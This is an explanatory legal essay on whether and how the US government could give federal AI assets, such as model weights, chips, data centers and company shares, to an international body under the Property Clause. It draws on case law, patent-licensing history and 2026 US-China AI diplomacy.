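# Congress's Property Clause power and the transfer of federal AI assets to an international body

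## The Property Clause and the question of giving AI assets to an international body

The Property Clause, Article IV, Section 3, Clause 2 of the US Constitution, gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property, which means conveying an interest in it by sale, gift or other means, and to make rules for the property the government keeps. For most of the clause's history, Congress has used it mainly for land, to sell off the western territories, to govern them in the meantime, and to run the national parks and forests. But the clause also covers "other Property", and federal property can now include trained AI models, the chips that run them and the buildings that house the chips.

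If the United States joined an international body, an organization that states create by agreement and that has its own legal personality, it would need legal authority to transfer any of its AI assets to that body. The President negotiates with foreign governments and the Senate consents to treaties, but the Property Clause gives power over federal property to Congress, which includes the House of Representatives. How these provisions interact has long been disputed, most famously over the Panama Canal treaties of the late 1970s.

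### The words of the clause

The Property Clause lets Congress "dispose of" federal property and make "all needful Rules and Regulations" for it. It describes that property as "the Territory or other Property belonging to the United States" (Justia, *Public Lands*).

The important words for a gift are "dispose of". The Supreme Court's land cases, as Justia summarizes them, let Congress set the times, conditions and mode of a transfer and choose who receives the property. The power also covers whole territories, and Annenberg Classroom, a civics site, gives the independence of the Philippines as an example. In *The Property Clause*, a 2025 Heritage Foundation essay, Judge Ryan Holte of the US Court of Federal Claims argues that in 1787 to dispose of land meant to manage or govern it, and that the clause never allowed the government to keep land forever. He is arguing against permanent federal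 ownership in the western states, and nothing in his argument denies Congress the power to part with property.

The meaning of "needful Rules and Regulations" is more disputed. An older essay, the Heritage Foundation's *Property Clause*, describes three theories of the phrase. Under the proprietary theory, Congress has only the powers of an ordinary landowner. The protective theory also lets Congress pass laws that shield federal property, such as from trespass or state taxes. Under the police power theory, Congress can pass any kind of legislation for federal land, including a criminal code. The Supreme Court in effect adopted the police power theory in *Kleppe v. New Mexico* (1976), a case about wild horses and burros, though the essay expresses doubt that the Framers intended such a broad power. The dispute matters less for a transfer than for regulation, because even under the proprietary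 theory Congress can decide, like any owner, whether to sell or keep its property.

The phrase "Territory or other Property" came late in the drafting. On August 18, 1787, the Constitutional Convention referred a proposed power to dispose of "unappropriated lands" to a committee. On August 30, Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania proposed the broader wording, and only Maryland voted against it. On a plain reading, that wording covers computer chips as well as land. But Holte quotes law professor Robert Natelson's much narrower view that "other Property" meant federally owned land inside a state. If Natelson is right, the clause does not cover chips, and Congress's authority to give them away must come from elsewhere in the Constitution.

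The clause ends with a proviso that no part of the Constitution should be read to "Prejudice any Claims" that the United States or an individual state might have. The proviso came from a dispute over the western lands, which some states claimed and others thought should belong to the nation. Madison's notes of the debate, reproduced by Teaching American History, record that Daniel Carroll of Maryland moved to protect the United States' claim, under the peace treaty with Britain, to vacant lands. He said he also had some states' claims in mind. James Wilson of Pennsylvania preferred to add nothing and leave the disputed subject as it was. The Convention's official journal, available from the Quill Project, records a proposal from Maryland that would have let the Supreme Court decide all such claims. The delegates set it aside and took up Morris's text, which preserves the claims without specifying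 who should judge them.

The proviso therefore does not change who holds title (legal ownership, as distinct from possession, control or a right of use). It has little bearing on AI. If a state claimed a share in a federal data center, the Property Clause would not defeat the claim. The proviso covers only the claims of governments, so a private company that disputes the government's ownership of a model would have to rely on other parts of the Constitution.

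The Property Clause gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property and mentions no other institution, but it does not expressly make that power exclusive. If the power is exclusive, Congress must authorize any transfer under the clause, whereas if it is concurrent, a treaty might also transfer the property, without a vote in the House.

### How the United States can act or bind itself

The United States can give property away by statute, without a foreign agreement. It can also promise property to other countries. American law has several forms for such promises, and they differ mainly in who votes on them.

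| Form | Who approves it | Does the House vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Majorities of both houses and the President, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | Yes |
| Treaty | The President, with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present | No |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The President, with authority from an ordinary act of both houses | Yes |
| Executive agreement under a treaty | The President, relying on a treaty that the Senate approved earlier | No |
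| Sole executive agreement | The President, on presidential authority alone | No |

In international law, any binding agreement between states is a treaty, but in US domestic law the word covers only agreements that go through the Senate. Few US international agreements are now treaties in the domestic sense. *International Law and Agreements*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Mulligan, 2023), reports estimates that executive agreements make up more than 90 percent of the total.

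Congress can authorize a congressional-executive agreement before the negotiations or approve one afterwards. Advance authorization is more common, according to a Brookings reference sheet (2020). The CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, authorized data-sharing agreements with certain foreign governments in advance. By contrast, the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada that replaced NAFTA was signed before Congress approved it. The practice goes back to 1792, when the Second Congress let the postmaster general make arrangements with foreign post offices. Even so, Mulligan notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled directly on whether congressional-executive agreements are constitutional, and that no court has held executive agreements fully interchangeable with treaties.

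Sole executive agreements have the narrowest legal basis. The Supreme Court has upheld them for settling claims with foreign nations, and Presidents have used them for major matters, including the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. If the President's own authority over a subject is unclear and Congress objects, it is uncertain whether a court would give effect to the agreement.

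Some scholars also defend an in-between kind of executive agreement, arguing that the President needs no specific authority to *make* an agreement if existing law already lets the executive branch carry it out, the agreement changes no domestic law, and Congress has not opposed it. The Obama administration used similar reasoning for the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. An administration that already had statutory power to donate computers might well make the same argument. Critics reply that the separation of powers requires every agreement to rest on the Constitution, a treaty, or an act of Congress.

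A treaty can bind the United States under international law without changing domestic law. A self-executing treaty takes effect as domestic law without a further act of Congress. A treaty that is not self-executing still binds the United States to its treaty partners, but courts cannot enforce it until Congress passes a law to implement it. If such a treaty promised 10,000 chips, the United States would owe them under international law, but the treaty itself would not give any official domestic authority to deliver them.

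According to Brookings, the State Department generally chooses the form of an international agreement, in consultation with other agencies and sometimes with Congress. The executive branch therefore makes the initial choice, and it has an obvious interest in forms that need fewer votes. The Senate has some leverage once it receives a treaty, because it can attach conditions to its consent that the President must accept in order to ratify. The House has no similar opportunity to set conditions on a treaty.

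### What there is to give, and why anyone would give it

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. Compute means the chips and machines that train and run models. A data center is the building that houses them, with the electricity supply, cooling and network links that thousands of chips need.

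If a federal agency ships a rack of chips to Geneva, the United States no longer has the rack, but if the agency sends a copy of a model's weights, the United States still has its own copy, which works as well as before. It does lose control over who else can use the model. That loss is hard to undo, since the recipient can make further copies and nobody can easily prove that a file no longer exists. Property law developed around things that only one party can hold at a time, so it applies awkwardly to a copied file.

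Proposals for a jointly run international AI project raise the question of a gift. Some are modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states fund together. Members could pay their share in money, but the project would then need time to train models and build data centers, so a government that already owned such things might prefer to contribute them directly. It might also want to prove that it had given up sole control of a dangerous system, which it could not do by paying cash.

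### The diplomatic setting in late 2026

The diplomacy of 2026 stops well short of such a transfer. In May, after President Trump's visit to China, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, when President Xi Jinping came to Washington, the two sides set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both governments' announcements. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a further meeting by November, and the incident channel. Neither passage provides for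 handing over models, chips, facilities or any other asset.

Even the channel was vaguely defined. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would call for its use or what each side would tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement Bessent described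 covers how AI is used and does not address who owns it.

Legally, these arrangements most resemble what Mulligan calls non-binding instruments, which may carry political weight but create no new legal obligations and leave existing legal authority unchanged. A promise to talk does not require authority under the Property Clause. Transferring assets would be a different kind of act, and the administration has signalled that it does not want to go in that direction. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a post that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A transfer to an international body is therefore hypothetical for now, though the rules that would govern it are mostly old ones made for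 land, ships and surplus equipment.

### An invented example

It helps to have something definite to test those rules on. The following package is invented, and no government has offered it to anyone. The United States proposes to contribute:

- (a) the weights of a model that a national laboratory trained;
- (b) 10,000 AI chips that a federal agency bought for $400 million, or $40,000 each;
- (c) the data center building that houses the chips, and the federal land under it;
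- (d) a 10 percent shareholding in a private AI developer, of the kind that proposals for federal stakes in AI companies would create;
- (e) the weights of another model, which the government seized from a private developer.

The recipient is a body that several countries created by treaty. The United States has one vote in it, so after the transfer the other members could outvote it on how to use the assets or whether to transfer them to someone else.

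The five assets raise different legal questions. The land in (c) is the kind of property the Framers had in mind, and the chips in (b) are at least physical objects with a purchase price. The government could give the body a copy of the laboratory's weights in (a) and keep the original. The shares in (d) would give the body a stake in a company but no model or machines. The weights in (e) may not belong to the United States, because taking possession of a thing does not always bring title to it.

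Whether each of them could lawfully be given away depends on three questions. The first is whether the asset is federal property. If the United States only possesses the asset or holds a license to use it, it cannot give away ownership. The second is whether the transaction is a disposal. A loan, a right of access or a copied file may leave the government's own interest intact, in which case the power to dispose may not apply. The third is who has authorized the transaction: Congress by statute, the President and Senate by treaty, or the President alone.

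## Which AI assets the United States owns

The Property Clause covers only property "belonging to the United States". Courts read "other Property" broadly, so few kinds of asset fall outside the clause, and most of the doubt about AI assets concerns what interest the government has in them. A federal agency can operate a machine, use a model or hold shares in the model's developer without owning the machine or the model.

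### Property other than land

The leading case, *Ashwander v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1936), concerned electricity from Wilson Dam, which the federal government had built on the Tennessee River. In 1934 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, agreed to sell surplus electricity from the dam to the Alabama Power Company, and some of the company's preferred shareholders sued to stop the deal. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it. The government had full title to the dam site and exclusive control of the water power, and the Court held that the water power, the right to convert it and the resulting electricity all belonged to the United States. Quoting Joseph Story's nineteenth-century commentaries on the Constitution, the Court read the Property Clause as covering "all other personal and real property rightfully belonging to the United States". In law, personal property is roughly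 everything except land and what is fixed to it.

Courts have held that the Property Clause covers electric current, so it also covers computer chips. For the courts, at least, this rules out Robert Natelson's reading of "other Property" as land only, though scholars can still argue about what the drafters intended.

The shareholders also argued that the government could sell only power that would otherwise go to waste, but the Court disagreed. It compared the electricity to coal, silver and oil on federal land, which the United States may extract and sell in whatever amount Congress chooses. By the same reasoning, Congress can dispose of chips even if they are not left over from another federal job. The government conceded that it could acquire and sell this electricity only because the dam that produced it served a constitutional purpose, in this case defense and navigation. A weapons laboratory's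 computers would easily meet that condition. The Court declined to consider whether the government could use its electricity to run a steel mill or a shoe factory, and a federal project that trained models only to sell them would be closer to those undecided cases.

In *Alabama v. Texas* (1954), a short unsigned ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court said Congress's power reaches "any kind of property" belonging to the United States. That wording would cover a debt owed to the government as well as a physical object such as a truck.

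Federal property also includes patents. In *Tektronix Inc. v. the United States* (U.S. Court of Claims, 1965), an oscilloscope maker sued the government for using its inventions, and the government counterclaimed that the company had used two patents belonging to the Army and the Navy. This was the government's first attempt to sue a citizen for infringing one of its patents. The court did not question that the United States could own a patent. It dismissed the counterclaim because both services had for years let anyone use their patents for free, which gave the company an implied license. *Issue to be Resolved with Federal Property and Administrative Services Act*, a legal memorandum, concludes that the general federal property act covers government-owned patents.

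### Machines that agencies own, lease or host

Much of the government's own computing power is in the supercomputers at the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The department's slide deck *About the Genesis Mission* puts their combined capacity at more than 4 zettaflops (4 sextillion low-precision calculations a second), using about 230 megawatts of power.

Contractors run nearly all of these laboratories for the department, but their management contracts generally give the government title to equipment that the contractors buy with federal money. Anyone planning a gift would still have to check the contract and purchase papers for each machine.

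Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is leasing Lux, one of two new supercomputers it is working on with the chipmaker AMD. The other is Discovery. Gina Tourassi, who directs computing at the laboratory, said in GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026), "ORNL is not buying the system, but we are leasing it." The laboratory operates Lux and supplies the data, space, power and cooling, but the United States has only the right to use the machine for the term of the lease. It could transfer that right to an international body if the lease allowed it, but it could not transfer the machine.

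Arrangements like Lux may become more common. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said that the government will not design or build the biggest new machines and would rather make business deals with industry. By May 2026 the Energy Department had agreements with 24 companies, among them NVIDIA, which is helping Argonne National Laboratory build two more supercomputers, Solstice and Equinox. If many of those deals follow the Lux pattern, the compute available to the government could grow a great deal without increasing the amount it could transfer.

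The department's slides also describe a consortium whose members intend to contribute computing power and "AI tokens". Tokens are small units of text that companies use to measure use of their models, so a contribution of tokens amounts to prepaid use. No tokens remain to transfer after the laboratories use them.

When a private data center sits on leased federal land, the government is the landlord, the reverse of its position at Oak Ridge. The government owns the land and is entitled to the rent, while the company normally owns the chips and, depending on the lease, the building. The United States could convey its interest in the land to the international body, but the company's lease would ordinarily continue, so the body would receive rent but no compute.

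### Models that agencies build or use

The government's own models are harder to classify than its machines. President Trump's November 2025 executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, created an Energy Department program to train scientific AI models on federal datasets. Under the order, the Energy Secretary must "establish clear policies for ownership, licensing, trade-secret protections, and commercialization" of the intellectual property the program produces. The order set no deadline for these policies, though it did for several other tasks, such as 90 days to identify available computing resources and 270 days to demonstrate a working platform.

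It also provides for joint work with companies, through cooperative research agreements and model-sharing agreements, and for the use of proprietary data alongside federal data. Depending on its terms, such an agreement could give ownership of a model to the government, the contractor that runs the laboratory, or the company. So the United States does not necessarily own a model trained at a national laboratory, even one trained on a federal supercomputer.

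*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports $320 million in awards, including $30 million for a consortium led by Argonne to build self-improving scientific models. Another $40 million went to the American Science Cloud, which will host models and data and distribute them to researchers outside the laboratories. If the laboratories publish a model's weights, an international body can download them, and the United States has little left to offer except support and newer versions.

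An agency that uses a commercial model under contract usually buys access to a system on the company's servers and never holds the weights. Even if the company installs a copy on a secure government network, the agency has only a license to run that copy for agreed purposes, and the company keeps all other rights. The United States could not give such a model to an international body without the company's consent, even if its agencies depended heavily on it.

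### Federal shareholdings

Since August 2025 the government has also become a large investor in technology companies, starting with Intel. The Commerce Department agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, about $8.9 billion in all, for a 9.9 percent stake. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, notes that much of the money came from grants the government had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking. By November 2026, she writes, the administration had bought stakes in 40 companies.

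The government's stake in Intel gives it little control over the company. According to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026), the government has no board seat and no special right to information, and it has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government received about two-thirds of the shares when the deal closed. The rest went into escrow, to be released as Intel meets milestones in a Pentagon chip program. Until those shares are released, the United States has only a conditional claim to them, and it could transfer only that claim.

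The government's title to some of its stakes is open to challenge. Roytburg found holdings at four agencies and no consolidated list, and concluded that only the Development Finance Corporation, which Congress created to make development investments abroad, has clear statutory authority to own equity. The Council on Foreign Relations also counts the Small Business Administration among the few agencies with such authority, but neither source includes the Commerce Department. The administration relies on the CHIPS Act and other supply-chain laws for its authority. In Fortune (2026), Josh Lipsky of the Atlantic Council warned that a ruling against the Intel deal would have broad consequences for the others, and the law professor Ann Lipton said that it would call other CHIPS Act stakes into question. In *Ashwander*, the Supreme Court referred to property that the United States had "constitutionally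 acquired". An international body offered Intel shares would want to know whether an agency had bought them lawfully.

The United States does not yet own a stake in a leading AI developer. In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that each leading company give the government a 5 percent stake (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes a bill that would go further by requiring companies to hand over equity, with voting rights and board seats. It notes that the companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill's constitutionality, and that as of July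 the White House had released no details of its own plans.

Even if one of these plans succeeded, the government would own shares but no model weights. The authority for this is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003). Farm workers had sued over exposure to a pesticide, and two chemical companies brought into the case claimed to be legal instrumentalities of Israel, which had owned a majority of a company several tiers above them. The Court rejected the claim because a corporation and its shareholders are separate legal persons, so a parent company does not own its subsidiary's assets merely because it owns the shares. The companies also pointed out that Israel had exercised considerable control over them, but the Court answered that control and ownership are "distinct concepts". Courts disregard the separation between a corporation and its shareholders only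 in rare cases, such as fraud.

*Dole Food* interpreted a statute on the immunity of foreign states. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in part, argued that "owned" can have a looser meaning when that fits a statute's purpose. Congress could write a law that treats a shareholder as an owner in some contexts. But Breyer did not dispute the ordinary rule of corporate law that a corporation's assets belong to the corporation and not to its shareholders. Without a special statute, that rule would apply to a developer's weights even if the government held every share.

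A large shareholder can also get weights to an international body by electing directors who will share them. In *Springer v. Government of the Philippine Islands* (1928), which concerned the Philippine government's shares in a coal company and a bank, the U.S. Supreme Court treated voting public shares as an executive function. Such a vote would not dispose of federal property, because the weights would pass from the company to the body without ever belonging to the United States. But a 10 percent holder would need the support of many other shareholders.

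### What there is to own in a set of weights

Even if a national laboratory trained a model without any company, it is not obvious what the United States owns. American law has no single right of ownership in a model, and several different rights can apply to the same weights.

**The copy.** If an agency owns the drive that stores the weights, it can give the drive away, and the recipient gets a working model. Whether the government also owns the numbers on the drive is less clear. *Ashwander* gives some support to the view that it does, because electricity is intangible too and the Court relied partly on the government's control of its source. But a customer who uses a kilowatt-hour uses it up, so electricity behaves like an ordinary good. Weights are information, and the law generally gives people particular rights over information, such as copyright or trade secrecy, without making the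 information itself their property. (The general federal property statute adds a complication by leaving government records out of its definition of property.)

Trade secrecy is probably the most valuable right for a private developer. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A federal laboratory that guarded its weights could argue for the same protection, though agencies do not usually compete in a market. They more often keep secrets through classification, which restricts access to information without making it anyone's property. The United States could disclose the weights to the international body under a duty of confidence, but a leak by one member country would end the secrecy for everyone.

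The government has a weak claim to AI assets under copyright law. Section 105 of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 105) denies U.S. copyright to works that federal employees prepare as part of their duties, although the government may hold copyrights that others transfer to it. Most people at the national laboratories work for contractors, so section 105 does not automatically rule out copyright in what they write, and the government could own that copyright if the contractor assigned it.

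There may be no copyright in model weights at all. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture made by his AI system (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Copyright Office refused, and the federal appeals court in Washington agreed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work must have a human author. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, but it could still take up the human-authorship requirement in a later case (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

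Thaler's case was about a picture and did not decide anything about weights, but its reasoning applies to them fairly well. Engineers choose the data and write the training program, but an automatic process then sets the weights, which are billions of numbers that no person picks. A developer might reply that the engineers' choices amount to authorship, and no decision discussed here settles the point. The case for copyright in the training code is stronger because people write at least some of it. The government could convey a copyright in code if it owned one, but it should not promise an international body a copyright in weights.

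**Patents.** The United States can own a patent on a training method or a chip design. It can license the patent or, with authority from Congress, assign it to someone else. The attorney general's opinion quoted in *Tektronix* treats an exclusive license as a disposal. But a patent covers an invention, not a particular set of numbers such as a model's weights. An American patent has effect only in the United States, so a body running the model in Geneva would not need one.

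Contract rights may matter most in practice. A federal laboratory may have trained its model on data that a publisher licensed for research only, or adapted a company's model. The government can then transfer only what its agreements allow. If a license bars transfer to third parties, the government could not give the model to an international body, even if it owned every drive that stored the model.

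The United States can give away storage drives, patents and any copyrights it holds, and it can share secret information. It can also transfer contract rights where the contract permits. It cannot convey a model as a single piece of property, so a deed of gift would have to list each right separately.

### Seized models

In an emergency, the government might use its legal powers to take a model from its developer. Whether it could then give the model away would depend on what it had taken.

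In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The commerce secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the United States, and the companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Truman had no authority for the seizure. Even a lawful order of this kind would have given the government only control of the mills. The companies would still have owned them, so the United States could not have given them to another country.

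The government can also take the use of a thing. *Ashwander* discusses an earlier case, *International Paper Co. v. United States*, in which the government requisitioned electrical power during wartime. A paper company lost the water it was entitled to under a lease, and the government had to compensate it. For AI, the equivalent would be an order that gave federal agencies all the computing time in a private data center for a year, while the owner kept the building and the chips.

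The United States comes to own seized property only through vesting, the legal step that transfers ownership. Congress provided for this in wartime with the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which allowed the government to seize and sell German property in the United States, including patents. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that Congress may authorize the government to seize and appropriate enemy property without compensation, and held that the former owners had no rights in the proceeds. The act is still in the U.S. Code (2023), with sections on conveying property to a custodian, claims to it and its return.

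To take property outright from an American developer, as opposed to an enemy, the government would need legal authority and would owe just compensation under the Fifth Amendment. It would also have to specify exactly what it was taking. If agents copy a developer's weights onto a federal drive, the developer keeps all its rights in them. Title to the developer's servers would not automatically include its trade secrets or copyrights. Until a lawful act vests those rights in the United States, Congress's power to dispose of federal property would not cover a "gift" of the seized weights, because they would still belong to someone else.

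### The five assets

The invented package therefore contains two assets with clear federal title and three with some doubt attached.

| Asset | What the United States owns | What it could give |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Weights of a laboratory's model | The drives, and any secrecy, patent or contract rights it holds; copyright is doubtful | A copy of the weights, with whichever of those rights it can transfer |
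| (b) 10,000 chips | Full title, because an agency bought them outright | The chips |
| (c) Data center building and land | Title to both | Both, subject to any leases or other private rights |
| (d) 10 percent of an AI developer | The shares, if an agency lawfully acquired them | The shares, with their votes and dividends, but no weights |
| (e) Weights seized from a developer | Nothing beyond possession, unless a lawful act has vested title | Nothing until title vests, and then only the rights that vested |

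The United States would need more than (b) and (c) to transfer a working data center. Chips need software that the manufacturer usually licenses rather than sells, and the building needs contracts for electricity and network service. The international body would have to get its own licenses and contracts, or the United States would have to get the suppliers' consent to transfer the existing ones.

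## Which transactions dispose of property

Disposing of federal property means parting with an interest in it, and most of what the government does with its property does not involve this. When the Energy Department writes security rules for a laboratory's computers, it regulates property that it keeps. When a laboratory runs a model for its own research, it uses federal property. If the department moves the model to another laboratory, only custody changes, meaning which office holds and looks after the model.

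The distinction matters because agencies regulate, use and look after property every day under general authority, whereas Attorneys General have long held, at least for patents, that an agency needs an act of Congress to part with it. An international body could receive anything from a login to a deed:

| Transaction | What the United States gives up | Is it a disposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to a model or machine | Some computing time | No, if the agency can end it |
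| Revocable permit | Sole use, until it cancels the permit | No |
| Lease | Possession for a fixed term | Yes |
| Non-exclusive license | Its right to object to one more user | No, if it can revoke the license and the holder cannot transfer it |
| Exclusive license | Its freedom to license anyone else | Yes |
| Gift of a copy of weights | Secrecy, and control over the copy | Unsettled |
| Assignment of all rights | Every legal right it holds in the thing | Yes |
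| Conveyance of land | Title to the land | Yes |

Nobody doubts that a deed to land or an assignment of every right in a patent disposes of property. The disputes have been about leases and licenses, and they bear directly on copies of model weights.

### Access, permits and leases

With remote access, the international body would send questions to a model that stays on federal machines and would receive only the answers. The agency could end access by closing the body's account.

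A permit to use federal property works much the same way. For nearly a century, ranchers grazed their animals on public land without a statute allowing it. In *Tektronix*, the U.S. Court of Claims compared the free use of government patents to this grazing. It quoted Supreme Court decisions that found an implied license, which lasted only until the government withdrew its consent. But the government could not withdraw consent retroactively. An agency that let an international body use a model for free could end that use at any time, but it could not charge for past use.

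The leading case on leases is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Gratiot* (1840), which arose from federal lead mines on the upper Mississippi. An 1807 act let the President lease the mines for up to five years. In September 1834, the Army major who supervised them gave John Gratiot and Robert Burton a one-year document headed "license for smelting". It let them buy ore from the miners, smelt it at the mines, take fuel, and grow feed for their draft animals. In return, they owed the United States six of every hundred pounds of lead they made. According to the government, they smelted about 2.4 million pounds and refused to hand over any of it.

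The government sued the smelters on their $10,000 bond. Their lawyer, Thomas Hart Benton, argued that the Constitution let Congress dispose of land and that "disposal is not letting or leasing". The Court held that the power to dispose includes the power to lease. It also treated the contract as a lease despite the word "license". The Court defined a lease as a contract that gives someone the possession and profits of land for a fixed period in return for rent. This contract met that definition, even though other people dug the ore and the smelters paid their rent in lead.

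An international body that took over a federal data center for five years and paid a fee would hold a lease under the Court's definition, whatever the parties called the agreement. If the body paid nothing, the agreement might fall outside that definition, even though the United States would have given up more by forgoing the fee.

Because the smelters' contract in *Gratiot* rested on the 1807 act, the case settled what Congress may authorize but not what an agency may do without Congress. The Court explained that the act kept the leases short because a long lease would get in the way if Congress wanted to do something else with the mines.

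### Licenses of federal patents

Government patents are the closest analogy to model weights, because many people can use an invention at once without using it up. A license is permission to use the invention. The government can grant non-exclusive licenses to any number of users, while an exclusive license includes a promise that nobody else will get one.

Kreeger's *The Control of Patent Rights Resulting from Federal Research* (1947) summarized nearly thirty years of Attorney General opinions. Without statutory authority, an agency could grant a revocable, non-transferable, non-exclusive patent license, with or without a royalty. It needed congressional authorization to grant an exclusive or irrevocable license or to assign the patent outright.

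According to Hougen's *Exclusive Licensing of Government-Owned Patents* (1975), a law student's paper, the Attorney General's 1924 opinion required specific authority from Congress for any transaction by which the government's control or possession of a patent is "lost, reduced, or abridged". The Attorney General's *Power of Secretary of Interior to grant licenses to use Mills patent* (1933) concerned a single invention, and Kreeger lists it among the opinions that let agencies grant revocable licenses on their own.

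Hougen also mentions a later finding about a company that wanted to use government geographical drawings to make globes. An exclusive license would have reduced the government's control so much that it needed approval from Congress. The drawings are more like AI model weights than a patent is, because drawings and weights are both information that anyone with access can copy.

The government gives up very little when it grants a non-exclusive license. In 1959 a Defense Department official told a Senate subcommittee that a license to a government patent was "relatively worthless", because the holder could not stop anyone else from using the invention. Companies were reluctant to spend money developing inventions on those terms. In 1971 a revised presidential policy called for exclusive licenses as well, and in February 1973 the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much federal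 property, published rules for granting them.

The consumer group Public Citizen and several members of Congress sued. On January 17, 1974, Judge Barrington Parker of the federal district court in Washington declared the rules void in *Public Citizen v. Sampson*. According to GAO's *Department Of Defense's Current Patent And Licensing Policies And Practices* (1974), the court ruled that the Constitution prohibits exclusive licenses of government-owned patents unless Congress authorizes them, and that Congress had not authorized GSA to grant any. The Defense Department told the military services not to issue exclusive licenses until the case was over.

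While its appeal was pending, the government relied partly on a rule change that defined the property interest in a patent as the right to exclude others, and reserved to the government the right to sue infringers under every license. On this theory, an exclusive licensee received no property. Hougen, who believed existing law already authorized the licenses, still thought the change useless. If the government promised to protect the licensee from infringers, it had in effect given the licensee the right to exclude, and without that promise the license was exclusive in name only and would attract no investors.

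The appeals court vacated Parker's ruling without deciding the point, because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the concrete injury a plaintiff must show before a federal court will hear a case. Nader (1978), the consumer advocate who founded Public Citizen, wrote to GSA that Parker's decision on the merits "remains untouched". That overstates the decision's remaining force, because a vacated judgment has no legal force, and by Hougen's account Parker had given no reasons for his ruling.

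Nader had better support from the Justice Department. He reports that in 1972 an assistant attorney general found exclusive licenses unconstitutional. The next year, Attorney General Elliot Richardson called it "Constitutionally suspect" to dispose of patent rights by contract without authorization from a valid statute.

A separate 1974 suit, also named *Public Citizen v. Sampson*, concerned contract clauses that gave companies rights in inventions they had not yet made. Judge Waddy of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed it, again for lack of standing, and the appeals court affirmed without a full opinion. Waddy did say that if such an invention were government property, a contract conveying rights in it would be unenforceable without authority from Congress. He relied on *Houghton v. United States* (1928), in which an agency had agreed that an employee could keep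 the title to his invention. That court held that the patent belonged to the government and that no official could "give away any interest in it".

No appeals court ruled on exclusive licenses in either *Sampson* case, so the rule rests mainly on *Houghton* and on the Attorney General opinions, which guide the executive branch but do not bind courts. For patents, the lack of an appellate ruling matters less than it did, because statutes now supply much of the authority. *Public Patent Powers*, a law review survey, counts 68 laws that expressly let officials make decisions about patents. *Houghton* is still a concern for any recipient of a federal asset, because a deed signed by an agency may have no effect if Congress never authorized the gift.

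### A copy of the weights

Suppose a national laboratory sends the international body a copy of its model's weights, asset (a) in the invented package, and keeps the original. There appears to be no decision on whether this disposes of federal property. The argument that it does not goes as follows:

1. To dispose of property is to part with an interest in it.
2. After the copy leaves, the laboratory has the same files and the same legal rights as before.
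3. The body has received only permission to use the model, and the United States can give the same permission to others.
4. An agency can give that kind of permission without Congress, as it can for patents.
5. So the laboratory has disposed of nothing, except perhaps the drive that carried the copy.

Unlike with a patent, the government might be unable in practice to revoke a license to use model weights. The Attorney General let agencies grant patent licenses that they could revoke and that the holder could not transfer. If a patent licensee keeps using an invention after revocation, the government can sue for infringement. If the international body kept running the weights after revocation, it might infringe nothing, because copyright in weights is doubtful. The United States would have to rely on its agreement with the body, and international organizations often have immunity from suit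 in national courts.

The opposing argument starts from what makes secret weights valuable:

1. The owner of secret weights can keep other people from using them, and much of their value lies in this.
2. Once a copy has left, the United States cannot recall it or control its use.
3. An agency needs authority from Congress for a transaction that reduces the government's control over its property.
4. So the laboratory needs authority from Congress to send the copy.

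This argument assumes that control over the weights is property. A statute gives a patent holder the right to exclude others, but the government's ability to exclude others from the weights may come only from locks and passwords. Losing a practical advantage does not always mean losing a legal interest. When American officials explain a secret technique to an ally, the United States loses an advantage, but few lawyers would call the briefing a conveyance. This objection is weaker if the weights qualify as a trade secret, because the government would then lose a legal right by disclosing them without confidentiality protections.

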